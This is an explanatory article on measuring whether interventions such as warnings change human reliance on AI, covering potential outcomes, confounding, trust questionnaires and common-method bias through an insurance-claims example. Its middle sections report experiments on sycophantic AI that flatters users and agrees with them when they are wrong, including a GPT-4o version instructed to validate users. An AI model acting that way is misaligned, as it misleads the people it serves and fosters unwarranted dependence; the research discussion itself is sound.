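# Causal evidence on whether interventions change human reliance on AI

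## What it means to say an intervention changes reliance on AI

Reliance on AI is the behaviour of acting on an AI system's output, for instance by accepting its diagnosis or price estimate. People err both by accepting wrong outputs and by rejecting correct ones. Many experiments therefore test interventions, which are deliberate changes meant to alter reliance, such as an explanation beside each output, a warning, a training course or an enforced delay before the person may answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and coded the interventions' impact as positive in seven, negative in five and without explicit effect in six. Some of this disagreement may be real, and some may arise because studies measured different things under the same name or could not have shown a causal effect.

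Suppose an insurer runs every claim through an AI system, which returns a verdict of pay or deny. A human reviewer sees the file and the verdict, then either accepts the verdict or rejects it by deciding the opposite. The AI is right on 80 of every 100 claims, meaning that a careful audit of the file would reach the same result. The insurer suspects that its reviewers accept too many of the 20 wrong verdicts, so it adds an on-screen warning that the system makes mistakes and that reviewers should check the file before accepting. The insurer wants to know whether the warning reduces overreliance.

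Lawmakers already rely on people to review AI decisions. Health insurers increasingly use AI to handle claims (KFF, *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*, 2026). Georgia's Senate Bill 444, effective from January 2027, allows them to use AI in their decisions but forbids adverse decisions until a qualified human has conducted a review involving a clinical peer (PYMNTS, *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, 2026). A New Jersey bill would bar insurers from letting AI make the final decision to deny a home, car or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation (Santiago, *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials*, 2026). Rules like these protect customers from AI errors only if human reviewers reject a useful share of wrong denials. Company policies that promise "a human in the loop" rest on the same assumption.

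### Trust, reliance and discrimination

Trust is an attitude towards the AI. If the insurer asks a reviewer to rate from 1 to 7 how far she can depend on the system, her answer measures trust. Reliance is what she does with the system's next verdict. Trust and reliance can differ. A reviewer with sixty files left on a Friday afternoon may accept verdicts she does not much trust, and one who trusts the system may still check every file because her manager audits her work. A reviewer's trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the AI is. This system gets about eight claims in ten right, so a reviewer who believes it is right about that often has calibrated trust.

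Overreliance can mean accepting a wrong verdict on a particular claim, or accepting verdicts across many claims more often than would give the best results. A reviewer can overrely in the first sense but not the second. Suppose an AI gives 100 verdicts, 80 of them right, to a reviewer who cannot tell which are wrong, and every mistake is equally bad. If she accepts them all, she decides 80 claims correctly. If she rejects ten at random, she will on average reject eight right verdicts and two wrong ones, and decide 74 claims correctly. Accepting every verdict therefore gives her the best results, even though 20 of the verdicts she accepts are wrong. Similarly, underreliance can mean rejecting a right verdict, or accepting verdicts less often than would give the best results.

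Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To improve at both, a reviewer needs better discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, which is separate from how often she accepts outputs overall. A warning that only makes her reject more outputs will lead her to accept fewer wrong ones but also to reject more right ones.

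This confusion appears in current experiments. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested four ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the richest. The displays changed how often people followed the AI, but people's ability to tell correct advice from flawed advice stayed about the same. Overriding the AI was more than twice as likely to introduce a human error as to correct a machine one, so following it more often raised the score, and a participant who accepted every output without looking would have scored 75%.

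### Where calibrated trust comes from

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" were applied to automation before today's AI existed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance that can end in poor monitoring or biased decisions, and "disuse" for the neglect of automation that could have helped. They argued that disuse commonly starts with false alarms, which occur when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, and which lead operators to ignore the alarm.

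Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) sets out a theory of trust built around the same two failures. In one example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In the other, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that is formed from beliefs and shapes intentions, which lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. They define calibration, a term taken from earlier work by Muir and by Lee and Moray, as the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They argue that trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, time and self-confidence also affect it. They recommend that designers aim for appropriate trust as a means to appropriate reliance.

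Research on AI advice had the same goal but a different set-up. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), studies of AI-assisted decisions surged around 2020 and borrowed their format from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Because these AI systems mostly gave one discrete answer per case, researchers could mark each decision as right or wrong.

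Calibrated trust is a limited target when reliance is judged case by case. A reviewer who correctly believes that the AI is right eight times in ten still does not know which two verdicts to reject. Simply making her more suspicious does not help. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) points out that lower trust makes overtrust less likely but also reduces reliance across the board, whereas the person needs to be able to identify reasons not to rely in a particular case. Lee and See had partly recognized this earlier, using the word "resolution" for how finely a person's trust tracks differences in the automation's capability, though most later discussion of calibration is about the overall level of trust.

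### The effect on one reviewer, and why nobody sees it

Suppose a reviewer works through a batch that contains 20 wrong verdicts, and let the outcome be how many of them she accepts. Write Y(1) for the number she would accept with the warning on her screen and Y(0) for the number she would accept without it. The causal effect of the warning on her is the difference:

Y(1) − Y(0)

These two numbers are her potential outcomes. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative, so the insurer also has to say what the other screen shows, which could be nothing or a neutral notice of the same size. The reviewer does the batch under only one condition, so nobody can observe what she would have done under the other. Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

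Giving the reviewer the batch twice solves the problem only with further assumptions. Holland contrasts a light switch with a fourth-grader on a year-long arithmetic course. Someone who flicks the switch on and off can reasonably assume that nothing else has changed, but the child cannot go back and take the ordinary course instead. The reviewer is more like the child, because she cannot unread the warning and will remember some of the files.

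Researchers can estimate an average effect over many people. The table gives invented potential outcomes for six reviewers and includes both columns, which no real study could fill in.

| Reviewer | Wrong verdicts accepted without warning, Y(0) | Wrong verdicts accepted with warning, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 12 | −4 |
| B | 15 | 11 | −4 |
| C | 14 | 13 | −1 |
| D | 10 | 8 | −2 |
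| E | 9 | 6 | −3 |
| F | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| Average | 12 | 10 | −2 |

The warning lowers the average from 12 accepted errors to 10, but reviewer F accepts more errors with it, perhaps because she takes it to mean that someone at head office is monitoring the system. Averages can hide many such differences between people. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives an example of a population of 20 in which a treatment helps six people and harms six, so the average effect is zero.

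Suppose the insurer shows the warning only to A, B and C, because they have the worst records. The warned reviewers will accept an average of 12 errors and the others 9, so the insurer may well conclude that the warning adds three accepted errors per reviewer. In fact, the warning reduces accepted errors by an average of two per reviewer. This is confounding, which occurs when something that affects the outcome (here, a habit of accepting too much) also influences who receives the treatment. *Causal Inference* gives a medical example in which aspirin halves the risk of death but appears to raise it by half, because doctors prescribe it to the patients at highest risk.

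Under random assignment, a reviewer's habits are no longer related to whether they get the warning. If the insurer draws three of the six names by lot, there are 20 possible draws. Drawing A, B and C gives the misleading +3, drawing D, E and F gives −7, and the average over all 20 draws is exactly −2. The result of a single draw among six people can still be far from the truth, but in a trial with several hundred people it seldom is. Each person still has one missing number, but chance now decides which one, so the unwarned group can stand in for what the warned group would have done without the warning. *Causal Inference* calls this property exchangeability.

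The −2 in the table is an estimand, the exact quantity a study tries to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021) asks researchers to define it precisely, without reference to any statistical model. "The effect of the warning on overreliance" is too vague. "The average change in wrong verdicts accepted per 20, among this insurer's reviewers in their first week with the warning, compared with no warning" is precise enough, and it shows that the estimand covers only the first week, so the figure for the first year might be different.

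Identification refers to the conditions under which we can learn that quantity, and not just an association, from the data. Random assignment supplies the most important condition, but there are others. For example, "the warning" must be one thing, since a permanent banner and a pop-up that disappears at a click may have different effects. There must also be no interference, which occurs when a warning given in one case changes what people do in another.

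Reverse causation, in which the supposed outcome changes the supposed cause, is a separate threat. HealthKnowledge's *Association and Causation* gives the example of drug use and poor mental wellbeing, where people may take drugs because they already feel bad. Claims reviewers may accept the AI's output because they trust it, but a reviewer who accepts nearly everything will rarely catch an error, and may come to trust the AI for that reason.

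### The main types of study

A cross-sectional survey measures everything at one time. The insurer might ask all its reviewers how much they trust the AI, whether they have noticed the warning and how often they reject a verdict, then look for correlations. Such a survey is cheap and reaches people who do the real job. But nobody assigned the warning or the trust at random, so confounding or reverse causation could explain any correlations.

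In an online experiment, researchers recruit participants over the internet, give them mock claims and randomly show the warning to some of them. Most evidence on appropriate reliance comes from studies of roughly this kind. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. The average study had about 309 participants. These experiments can give a clear causal answer for the people and tasks they include. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises one that randomly assigned 400 people to different presentations of AI advice on logic puzzles and on estimating numbers from images. A standing disclaimer and two other interventions each reduced overreliance in at least some configurations, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

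Many of these experiments use a two-step design in which the participant answers alone, sees the AI's output, and then answers again. The first answer shows what the participant would have decided without the AI. If a reviewer would have denied the claim anyway and the AI also recommends denial, her final denial doesn't show whether she relied on the AI, because she may just be following her own judgement, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes. Twenty of the 22 reviewed studies asked for a first answer, but doing so changes the task. In the insurer's office, the reviewer sees the AI's recommendation from the start, and she may treat it differently if she has already committed to an answer.

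A trial with professionals keeps the random assignment and the prepared cases, but the participants are working claims reviewers. They have the relevant expertise and habits, though they know that no customer will lose money over a mock file. In a field experiment, researchers randomise the warning within the live system while reviewers do their ordinary work on real claims. This comes closest to answering the insurer's question. Unlike with mock claims, however, someone must audit the files afterwards to establish which verdicts were wrong, and this is slow and sometimes inconclusive.

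In a natural experiment, an accident or an administrative decision determines who gets the intervention, rather than random assignment by the researchers. For example, a software update might bring the warning to one office in March and to another in June. Comparing the two offices is informative if the timing was unrelated to how their reviewers were behaving, but misleading if the March office went first because it had a problem.

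### What a sound claim needs

The insurer can say that its warning made reliance more appropriate only if five conditions are all met, and strong evidence for one does not make up for the failure of another.

1. The outcome must be valid. A lower trust rating is no evidence that reviewers accept fewer wrong verdicts, and a fall in accepted errors may come with a rise in sound verdicts overturned.
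2. The comparison must be fair. Warned and unwarned reviewers should differ only in the warning, and should face equally difficult claims. To find out whether reviewers do better with the AI than on their own, the study also needs a no-AI arm, a randomly assigned group that does the task without AI output.
3. The analysis must keep the randomisation. If the analyst drops everyone who admits to having ignored the warning, the remaining warned reviewers are the attentive ones, and the control group has no matching cut.
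4. The tasks must be representative, including the AI's errors. A warning that merely prompts people to reject more will look excellent in an experiment where half the verdicts are wrong, and may do harm in an office where one in five is.
5. The effect must last in use. The insurer needs the warning to work on a reviewer's five-thousandth claim, long after she has stopped reading it.

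## Stated trust and actual behaviour

The insurer could test its warning by asking reviewers how much they trust the AI, or by counting the wrong verdicts they accept. Asking is quicker because it takes five minutes at the end of a shift, while counting requires auditing files to establish which verdicts were wrong. But reported trust is a sound substitute for the count only if a warning that lowers it also lowers acceptance of wrong verdicts. A correlation between trust and acceptance does not guarantee this, since confounding could produce one even if lowering reviewers' trust would not change their behaviour.

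### What trust questionnaires ask

A trust questionnaire, or scale, is a list of statements that people rate for agreement, and a person's score is usually the average rating. AI researchers most often use a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote for automated systems in 2000. Seven of its 12 statements express trust (for example, that the system is dependable), and five express distrust (for example, that it behaves in an underhanded manner). A short version has three statements. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they could trust the AI tool, whether they were confident in it and whether it was reliable.

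Researchers validate a scale by gathering evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, followed the usual steps. They had a language model write 60 statements, cut these to 28 by automated analysis, and kept the ten that experts judged most relevant, such as "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice". Thirty lay people checked that the wording was clear. Then 385 adults in the UK received AI advice on a medical case and filled in the scale. Their answers to the trust statements agreed closely with one another, correlated at 0.67 with the Jian scale, and correlated only weakly with unrelated measures such as how mentally demanding the task felt. None of these checks involves what people did with the advice, so a scale can pass them all and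 still be a poor guide to reliance.

The Jian scale does poorly on one of the checks. Its developers treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one line, so many researchers reverse the five distrust answers and average all 12. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025), 1,485 people observed and rated interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A model that put trust and distrust on one line fitted the ratings badly, and the fit became acceptable only when the two were separate dimensions. So if the insurer's warning made reviewers warier but they still thought the AI just as useful, the averaged score would fall, and the insurer would report a loss of trust that had not occurred.

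Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the scales they borrow, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Researchers rarely check the new version. According to an expert review in George Mason University's database of human-robot interaction scales, the original scale's developers tested single words, but it is unclear whether they ever tested the full statements that people now rate.

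### Intending to rely and relying

Some trust scales include questions about what people would do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) uses an 11-item score that mixes beliefs about chatbots with intentions, such as "I would confidently act on the advice I was given by them". *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) treats the stated intention to use an adviser again as a "behavioral proxy". *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) bases its claim that a new trust scale predicts engagement partly on a correlation of 0.44 between trust scores and how often people said they used generative AI. The same people reported both their trust and their use in a questionnaire, which can inflate the correlation.

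Evidence that a trust measure predicts intended reliance is weaker than evidence that it predicts actual reliance, because people state their intentions before they face a specific case. A reviewer may sincerely intend to check doubtful denials, but she still has to notice that a particular denial is doubtful while forty other files are waiting. Stating the intention takes no effort, and because it concerns the AI in general, it doesn't show whether she can tell the AI's correct outputs from its wrong ones. Verí (2026) makes the same distinction in *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of ways to measure competent AI use. Verí notes that the Jian scale and its short form predict an intention to rely, but that the beliefs they measure are not direct evidence that a person can complete a task correctly.

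Stated trust and behaviour can even conflict. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reported low trust in AI but heavy reliance on it. They called it "terrible at math" and also their "only option" at two in the morning. They relied on it because it was always available and would not judge them, neither of which a trust questionnaire measures.

Self-ratings of skill also appear to be a weak guide to actual skill. Verí pooled three studies that had both asked people how well they understood AI and tested them on it, and found a correlation of 0.055 (95% interval −0.047 to 0.156). All three studies came from one research programme, so the result may not hold elsewhere, but it gives no support to the common practice of evaluating training by asking trainees whether they now feel better at judging AI output.

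### How well trust scores predict reliance

Kopka and colleagues did compare their scale with behaviour. Each participant read one patient case and chose between emergency care, non-emergency care and self-care at home, then saw the AI's recommendation and chose again. Because the first choice was recorded, the analysts could exclude everyone who had agreed with the AI from the start, which left 146 people. They counted a person as relying on the AI if the second choice matched its recommendation.

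| Questionnaire | Correlation with reliance | 95% interval | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in this piece of AI health advice | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 | 12% |
| Jian scale (trust in an automated system) | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 | 6% |
| General propensity to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 | 0.5% |

A correlation of 0.35 makes trust scores a useful but imprecise predictor of whether people follow advice. Suppose that half of all people follow the advice and that trust scores have a bell-shaped distribution. About 64% of the more trusting half would then follow it, compared with 36% of the less trusting half. Anyone who used the scores to predict who would follow the advice would be wrong more than a third of the time.

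Questionnaires seem to predict a decision better when they fit it more closely. General propensity to trust technology predicted almost nothing, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The health scale's lead over the Jian scale is less certain. If the two scales correlate as strongly among these 146 people as they do in the whole sample, a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.09.

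The correlation of 0.35 may partly reflect the effect of behaviour on stated trust, because participants rated their trust after making the second choice, and someone who has just switched to the AI's answer has a reason to say they trust it. The analysis also counted every switch to the AI's recommendation as reliance, whether or not the recommendation was right. Even a much higher correlation would therefore show that trusting people accept more advice, but not whether that advice was right.

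### How much measurement noise can explain

One defence of trust scales is that the correlations are low because the measurements are noisy. Noise does weaken correlations, and a standard formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Reliability here means the share of the variation in a measure that is not noise, from 0 to 1. It does not refer to how often the AI is right. The health trust scale's reliability is 0.94 by the usual estimate, which reflects how well the answers to its statements agree.

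Each participant made one decision about one case, and the result depended partly on which case came up. These data are not enough to calculate the reliability of a single decision, so the estimates below assume different values. If the reliability were 0.4, the observed correlation of 0.35 would imply a true correlation of about 0.57 (0.35 ÷ √(0.94 × 0.4), where 0.94 is the reliability of the questionnaire). If it were 0.6, the true correlation would be about 0.47. With a perfectly reliable behavioural measure, the true correlation would be 0.36, so noise in the questionnaire explains almost none of why the observed correlation is weak. Writing better trust statements would therefore not help much, but observing more decisions might.

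All three questionnaires were compared with the same behavioural measure, so noise in that measure does not explain why the general propensity scale did so much worse. If the decision has a reliability of 0.4 and the propensity scale one of 0.9, correcting for noise raises the observed correlation of 0.07 only to about 0.12.

The correction also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. People who rate their trust just after switching may adjust the rating to match, which would raise the observed correlation, and dividing by 0.61 would then magnify that increase. The 0.57 is best read as an estimate of the correlation without measurement noise, under the favourable assumption that the errors are unrelated. Kopka and colleagues describe their scale's power to predict behaviour as limited, and advise researchers to measure behaviour alongside trust whenever possible.

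### A warning that changed ratings of the AI

Correlations of this kind compare people with one another. To learn whether an intervention that changes trust also changes the AI's influence, researchers have to assign the intervention at random and measure both. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. In an earlier experiment, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic AI trusted it more and were less willing to repair the conflict than people who used a non-sycophantic version. Some legislative proposals would address sycophancy with warning labels.

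The researchers preregistered their predictions and analysis plan, recruited 2,800 people online and analysed 2,610. Each participant described a real dispute of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either no banner or one of three banners, which stayed above the chat. One group read that the chatbot was AI and not human. Another group, shown a sycophancy label, also read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The group shown an impact label read both statements and a warning that such behaviour harms relationships and well-being.

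Afterwards the participants rated the chatbot. They also rated how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The table gives the effect of each label compared with no label, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the two outcomes about the dispute.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
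|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the AI | under 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | under 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | under 0.08 either way | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
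| Intention to repair the conflict | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Telling people that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two explicit labels slightly lowered trust and perceived objectivity. A fall of 0.18 standard deviations moves the average person to about the 43rd percentile of the unlabelled group. Neither label had a statistically significant effect on how people judged their own conduct or what they intended to do about it, so an insurer that measured only trust would have concluded that such a label worked.

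It is harder to say whether the labels left the AI's influence unchanged. The researchers decided in advance to conclude that a label made no meaningful difference only if the interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For repair intentions, the "AI, not human" banner and the impact label pass this test, but the sycophancy label fails because its interval reaches 0.17. For the belief that one was in the right, the sycophancy and impact labels both fail, with possible improvements of 0.19 and 0.20, and the "AI, not human" banner is borderline. The paper's summary that labels do "not reliably reduce" the influence is accurate, but most of these intervals do not support its stronger statement that labels do not reduce it.

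The contrast between trust and influence is also less sharp than the significant and non-significant results suggest. The impact label lowered trust in the AI's performance and people's belief in their own rightness by nearly the same amount, 0.11 and 0.09. Measurement noise may account for the remaining difference, because it multiplies standardised effects by the square root of the measure's reliability. If the label truly shifted both by 0.12, a trust scale with a reliability of 0.9 would show about 0.11, and a single question with a reliability of 0.5, such as the one on rightness, would show about 0.08. The results for repair intentions are better evidence of a real gap, because they rest on three questions and centre on zero.

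The paper calls rightness and repair intent behavioural outcomes, but both are self-ratings made minutes after the chat, and nobody observed whether participants apologised. Because every participant talked to the sycophantic AI and none to a neutral one, the experiment also cannot show how much sycophancy influenced these participants, or what share of that influence a label could have removed.

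Warnings can reduce AI's influence in other settings. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) pooled two preregistered experiments with 3,208 people and found that warnings cut the AI's effect on attitudes and beliefs by 48%. The experiments recorded people's attitudes before the AI tried to change them, then compared the change with and without a warning. This comparison is closer to what the insurer wants to know than any rating of the AI would be.

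### Trusted advisers and good decisions

Many interventions aim to raise trust. A 2026 trial with 356 clinicians tested atomic fact-checking, which splits an AI's answer into single claims and checks each against a source. Its main outcome was trust. Trust ratings can show whether clinicians feel surer of answers presented this way, which a hospital may want to know before buying the system, but they can't show whether clinicians catch more errors. To measure that, researchers must include some answers they know are wrong and count how often each group acts on them.

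A hypothetical example shows how the two can diverge. Of 100 answers, 90 are right. Clinicians accept 70% of answers without the fact-check and 90% with it, whether an answer is right or wrong. With the fact-check, they accept 81 right answers instead of 63, and their trust has risen with good reason. But they also accept nine of the ten wrong answers instead of seven. They make more good decisions overall but catch one error instead of three. If the fact-check flagged most of the wrong answers, the outcome would be much better, but the trust score might be the same.

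People can also place more trust in a less accurate system. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one AI model different instructions and tested how often each version answered correctly when a simulated user argued with it. A version told to put accuracy first was correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version. Nearly 400 people then used the versions to discuss policy or improve an email. They rated the accurate version as less trustworthy, less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one. The versions did not differ significantly in how often participants changed their opinions or in the quality of the final emails, but with only about 50 people per version, each study could have missed moderate differences.

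Even a large difference in trust may not change behaviour when money is at stake. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity, knowing that the winner's decision would be carried out. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human adviser. Average donations did not differ significantly between the groups, at £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

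How participants divided the prize is a cleaner measure of behaviour than a stated intention. The paper concludes that neither chatbot nor human advice changes what people do, but the result supports a narrower conclusion. Where the advisers named a sum, chatbots and humans suggested almost the same one, about £36, so participants who trusted the chatbot more had much the same advice to follow. The estimate is also imprecise. The published figures imply that the effect of the chatbot compared with no advice could be anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. Since no division of the prize is correct, the experiment does not test whether trust leads people to accept errors.

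Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used physics, probability and logic questions with right answers. Participants answered alone, discussed some of the questions with an AI that argued for an assigned answer, and then answered again. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded them in 48% of cases, and one that had been right every time persuaded them in 38%. The researchers do not treat this difference as a real advantage for the wrong assistant. "Trust" in the title means being persuaded, which this report counts as reliance. A rating of the assistant would not have shown that people's willingness to follow it had no useful connection with whether it deserved to be followed.

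### When attitudes are the right outcome

Trust questionnaires are still useful. They can help the insurer find out whether reviewers will resent the new system, or whether they would choose to use it if it were optional. Attitudes can matter even when behaviour does not change. A reviewer who must use a system she distrusts may follow it as often as her colleagues do and be unhappier at work. Scharowski and colleagues argue that if trust is an attitude, a study that measures only reliance has not measured trust. Researchers who claim to have raised trust should therefore ask participants about it.

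Behavioural scores also have faults. Kopka and colleagues point out that their measure, a switch to the AI's recommendation, misses people who would have looked for a second source, waited a day or followed only part of the advice. A single decision is also noisy, but averaging several decisions reduces the noise. If one decision has a reliability of 0.2, and further decisions reflect the same tendency equally well, the average of 20 has a reliability of about 0.83. If the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.5, the attenuation formula then gives an observed correlation of about 0.44 for a study using the health trust scale, compared with about 0.22 for a single decision.

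Random variation in how many wrong verdicts each of the insurer's reviewers accepts makes the estimated difference between the warned and unwarned groups less precise but does not bias it, and a larger trial would reduce this imprecision. A larger trial that recorded only trust would estimate the warning's effect on trust more precisely, but the insurer would still have to audit the files to learn how many wrong verdicts its reviewers accept.

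## Surveys taken at one time and common-method bias

Suppose the insurer skips the audit and instead sends 1,000 of its reviewers a single questionnaire on their AI literacy (how well they understand what the system can and cannot do), their trust in the system and how much they rely on its verdicts. Reviewers who report more literacy also report more trust, and those who report more trust say they rely on the AI more. The questionnaire could produce this pattern even if neither literacy nor trust affected anything, so the pattern doesn't show that a training course would raise trust and, through it, reliance.

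### How one questionnaire can create a correlation

Some people agree with most questionnaire statements whatever the subject, and some choose the answers that make them look good. Someone who has just reported trusting the AI may also want her answer about relying on it to be consistent. When such habits raise or lower two scores together, they distort the correlation between them, which is called common-method bias.

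The surrounding questions can even change how strongly two survey answers correlate. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people rated how favourable an outcome was and how fair it was. The two ratings correlated at 0.10 when the neighbouring questions were positive and at 0.50 when they were negative.

A simple model shows how large the distortion can be. Put every score on a standard scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and treat it as a sum of three parts:

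score = (trait loading × trait) + (method loading × answering habit) + noise

The trait is what the researcher wants to measure, such as trust. Squaring a loading gives the share of the score's variance that comes from the trait or the method. With a trait loading of 0.75 and a method loading of 0.5, the trait accounts for 56% of the variance, the method 25% and noise 19%. That amount of method variance is ordinary. Podsakoff and colleagues averaged seven earlier analyses and found 41% for the trait, 24% for the method and 33% for random error.

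The correlation between two standardised scores is the average of their product. If the habit is unrelated to both traits, and the noise is unrelated to everything, most terms of that product average out to zero, which leaves:

observed correlation = (trait loading of x × trait loading of y × true correlation) + (method loading of x × method loading of y)

The table uses loadings of 0.75 and 0.5 for both scores.

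| True correlation | Trait term | Method term | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.28 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Two unrelated traits therefore appear to correlate at 0.25. With 1,000 reviewers, the 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.31, so the insurer would report a highly significant link that does not exist. A larger survey would not correct this error, because it would only narrow the interval around 0.25.

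The usual correction for measurement noise increases this bias. A shared answering habit also makes answers within a scale agree, so the reliability estimate includes variation from both the trait and the habit, and would be about 0.81 here. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.36 by 0.81 gives about 0.45, although the true correlation is 0.2.

Shared method can also lower a correlation. In the table's first row, a general tendency to agree hides almost all of a true correlation of −0.5. The method term is negative when a habit raises one score and lowers the other. For example, a reviewer who wants to look careful may claim to understand AI well and deny relying on it much. With method loadings of 0.5 and −0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.03.

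Correlations also fall when the two scores reflect different, weakly related habits. If the habits correlate at 0.3, the method term shrinks to 0.075, and a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.53, compared with 0.60 without any method variance. Analysts seldom know which situation applies, so they cannot subtract a standard amount from every survey correlation.

### What perfect measures would leave unsolved

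Even if the insurer could measure its reviewers' trust and reliance perfectly without asking them, which would eliminate common-method bias, the correlation could still mislead. Reviewers who handle simple claims see the AI get more verdicts right, so they trust it more. They also accept more verdicts, because their files contain less to dispute. If working on simple claims correlates at 0.5 with both trust and reliance, and nothing else connects the two, trust and reliance will correlate at 0.25.

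The arithmetic is the same as for the method term, but the correlation now reflects real differences between the reviewers, so better questions would not remove it. The insurer would have to compare reviewers with similar claims, and any other differences it had not recorded could still bias the comparison.

Reverse causation is also possible even with perfect measurement. Reviewers who rely on the AI every day may learn its quirks and so score higher on an AI literacy test. Literacy and reliance would then correlate because reliance had raised literacy, and a literacy course might not change reliance.

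### Why good fit does not establish direction

Researchers often present survey data as a structural equation model, a diagram in which arrows run from supposed causes to supposed effects. Software estimates a coefficient for each arrow and calculates the correlations that the diagram implies. The model fits if these are close to the observed correlations.

Suppose literacy correlates with trust at 0.5, and trust with reliance at 0.6. If literacy affects reliance only through trust, literacy and reliance should correlate at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. They should also correlate at 0.30 if relying on the AI builds trust and trust leads people to learn about it, or if trust affects both literacy and reliance. A survey that finds 0.30 therefore fits all three explanations perfectly.

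Literacy training would change reliance only if the first of these diagrams were right. Researchers cannot use fit statistics to choose among the three, because all three imply the same correlations. Poor fit can still be evidence against a model. If literacy and reliance correlated at 0.5, for example, none of the three diagrams would fit, and the researcher would have to add something to the model.

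The simplest addition is a direct arrow from literacy to reliance. The model then has three coefficients for three correlations, so it fits any data perfectly, whichever way its arrows point. The directions are assumptions from the researcher's theory, and readers should judge them as such.

### What the usual remedies can detect

Researchers most often respond to concerns about common-method bias with Harman's single-factor test. They put all the survey's statements into a factor analysis, which identifies a small number of underlying dimensions, and conclude that there is no problem if the first factor explains less than half of the variance.

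The insurer's questionnaire could easily pass the test. Suppose it has five statements each on literacy, trust and reliance, and the three traits are unrelated. Each statement has a loading of 0.75 on its own trait and 0.5 on answering habits common to all the statements. The first factor would explain 45% of the variance, so the test would clear the survey even though every correlation between the scales came from answering habits. King, Liu and colleagues (2007), in *Method Effects in IS Survey Research*, point out that the test detects bias only when it accounts for most or all of what the measures share. The test can also raise a false alarm when the traits really are closely related. Podsakoff and colleagues want researchers to stop using it.

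A marker variable is more informative. The researcher adds a question that has the same format but should have nothing to do with the topic, such as satisfaction with one's commute, and treats its correlation with the other scores as a measure of shared method. The simplest adjustment is:

adjusted correlation = (observed correlation − marker correlation) ÷ (1 − marker correlation)

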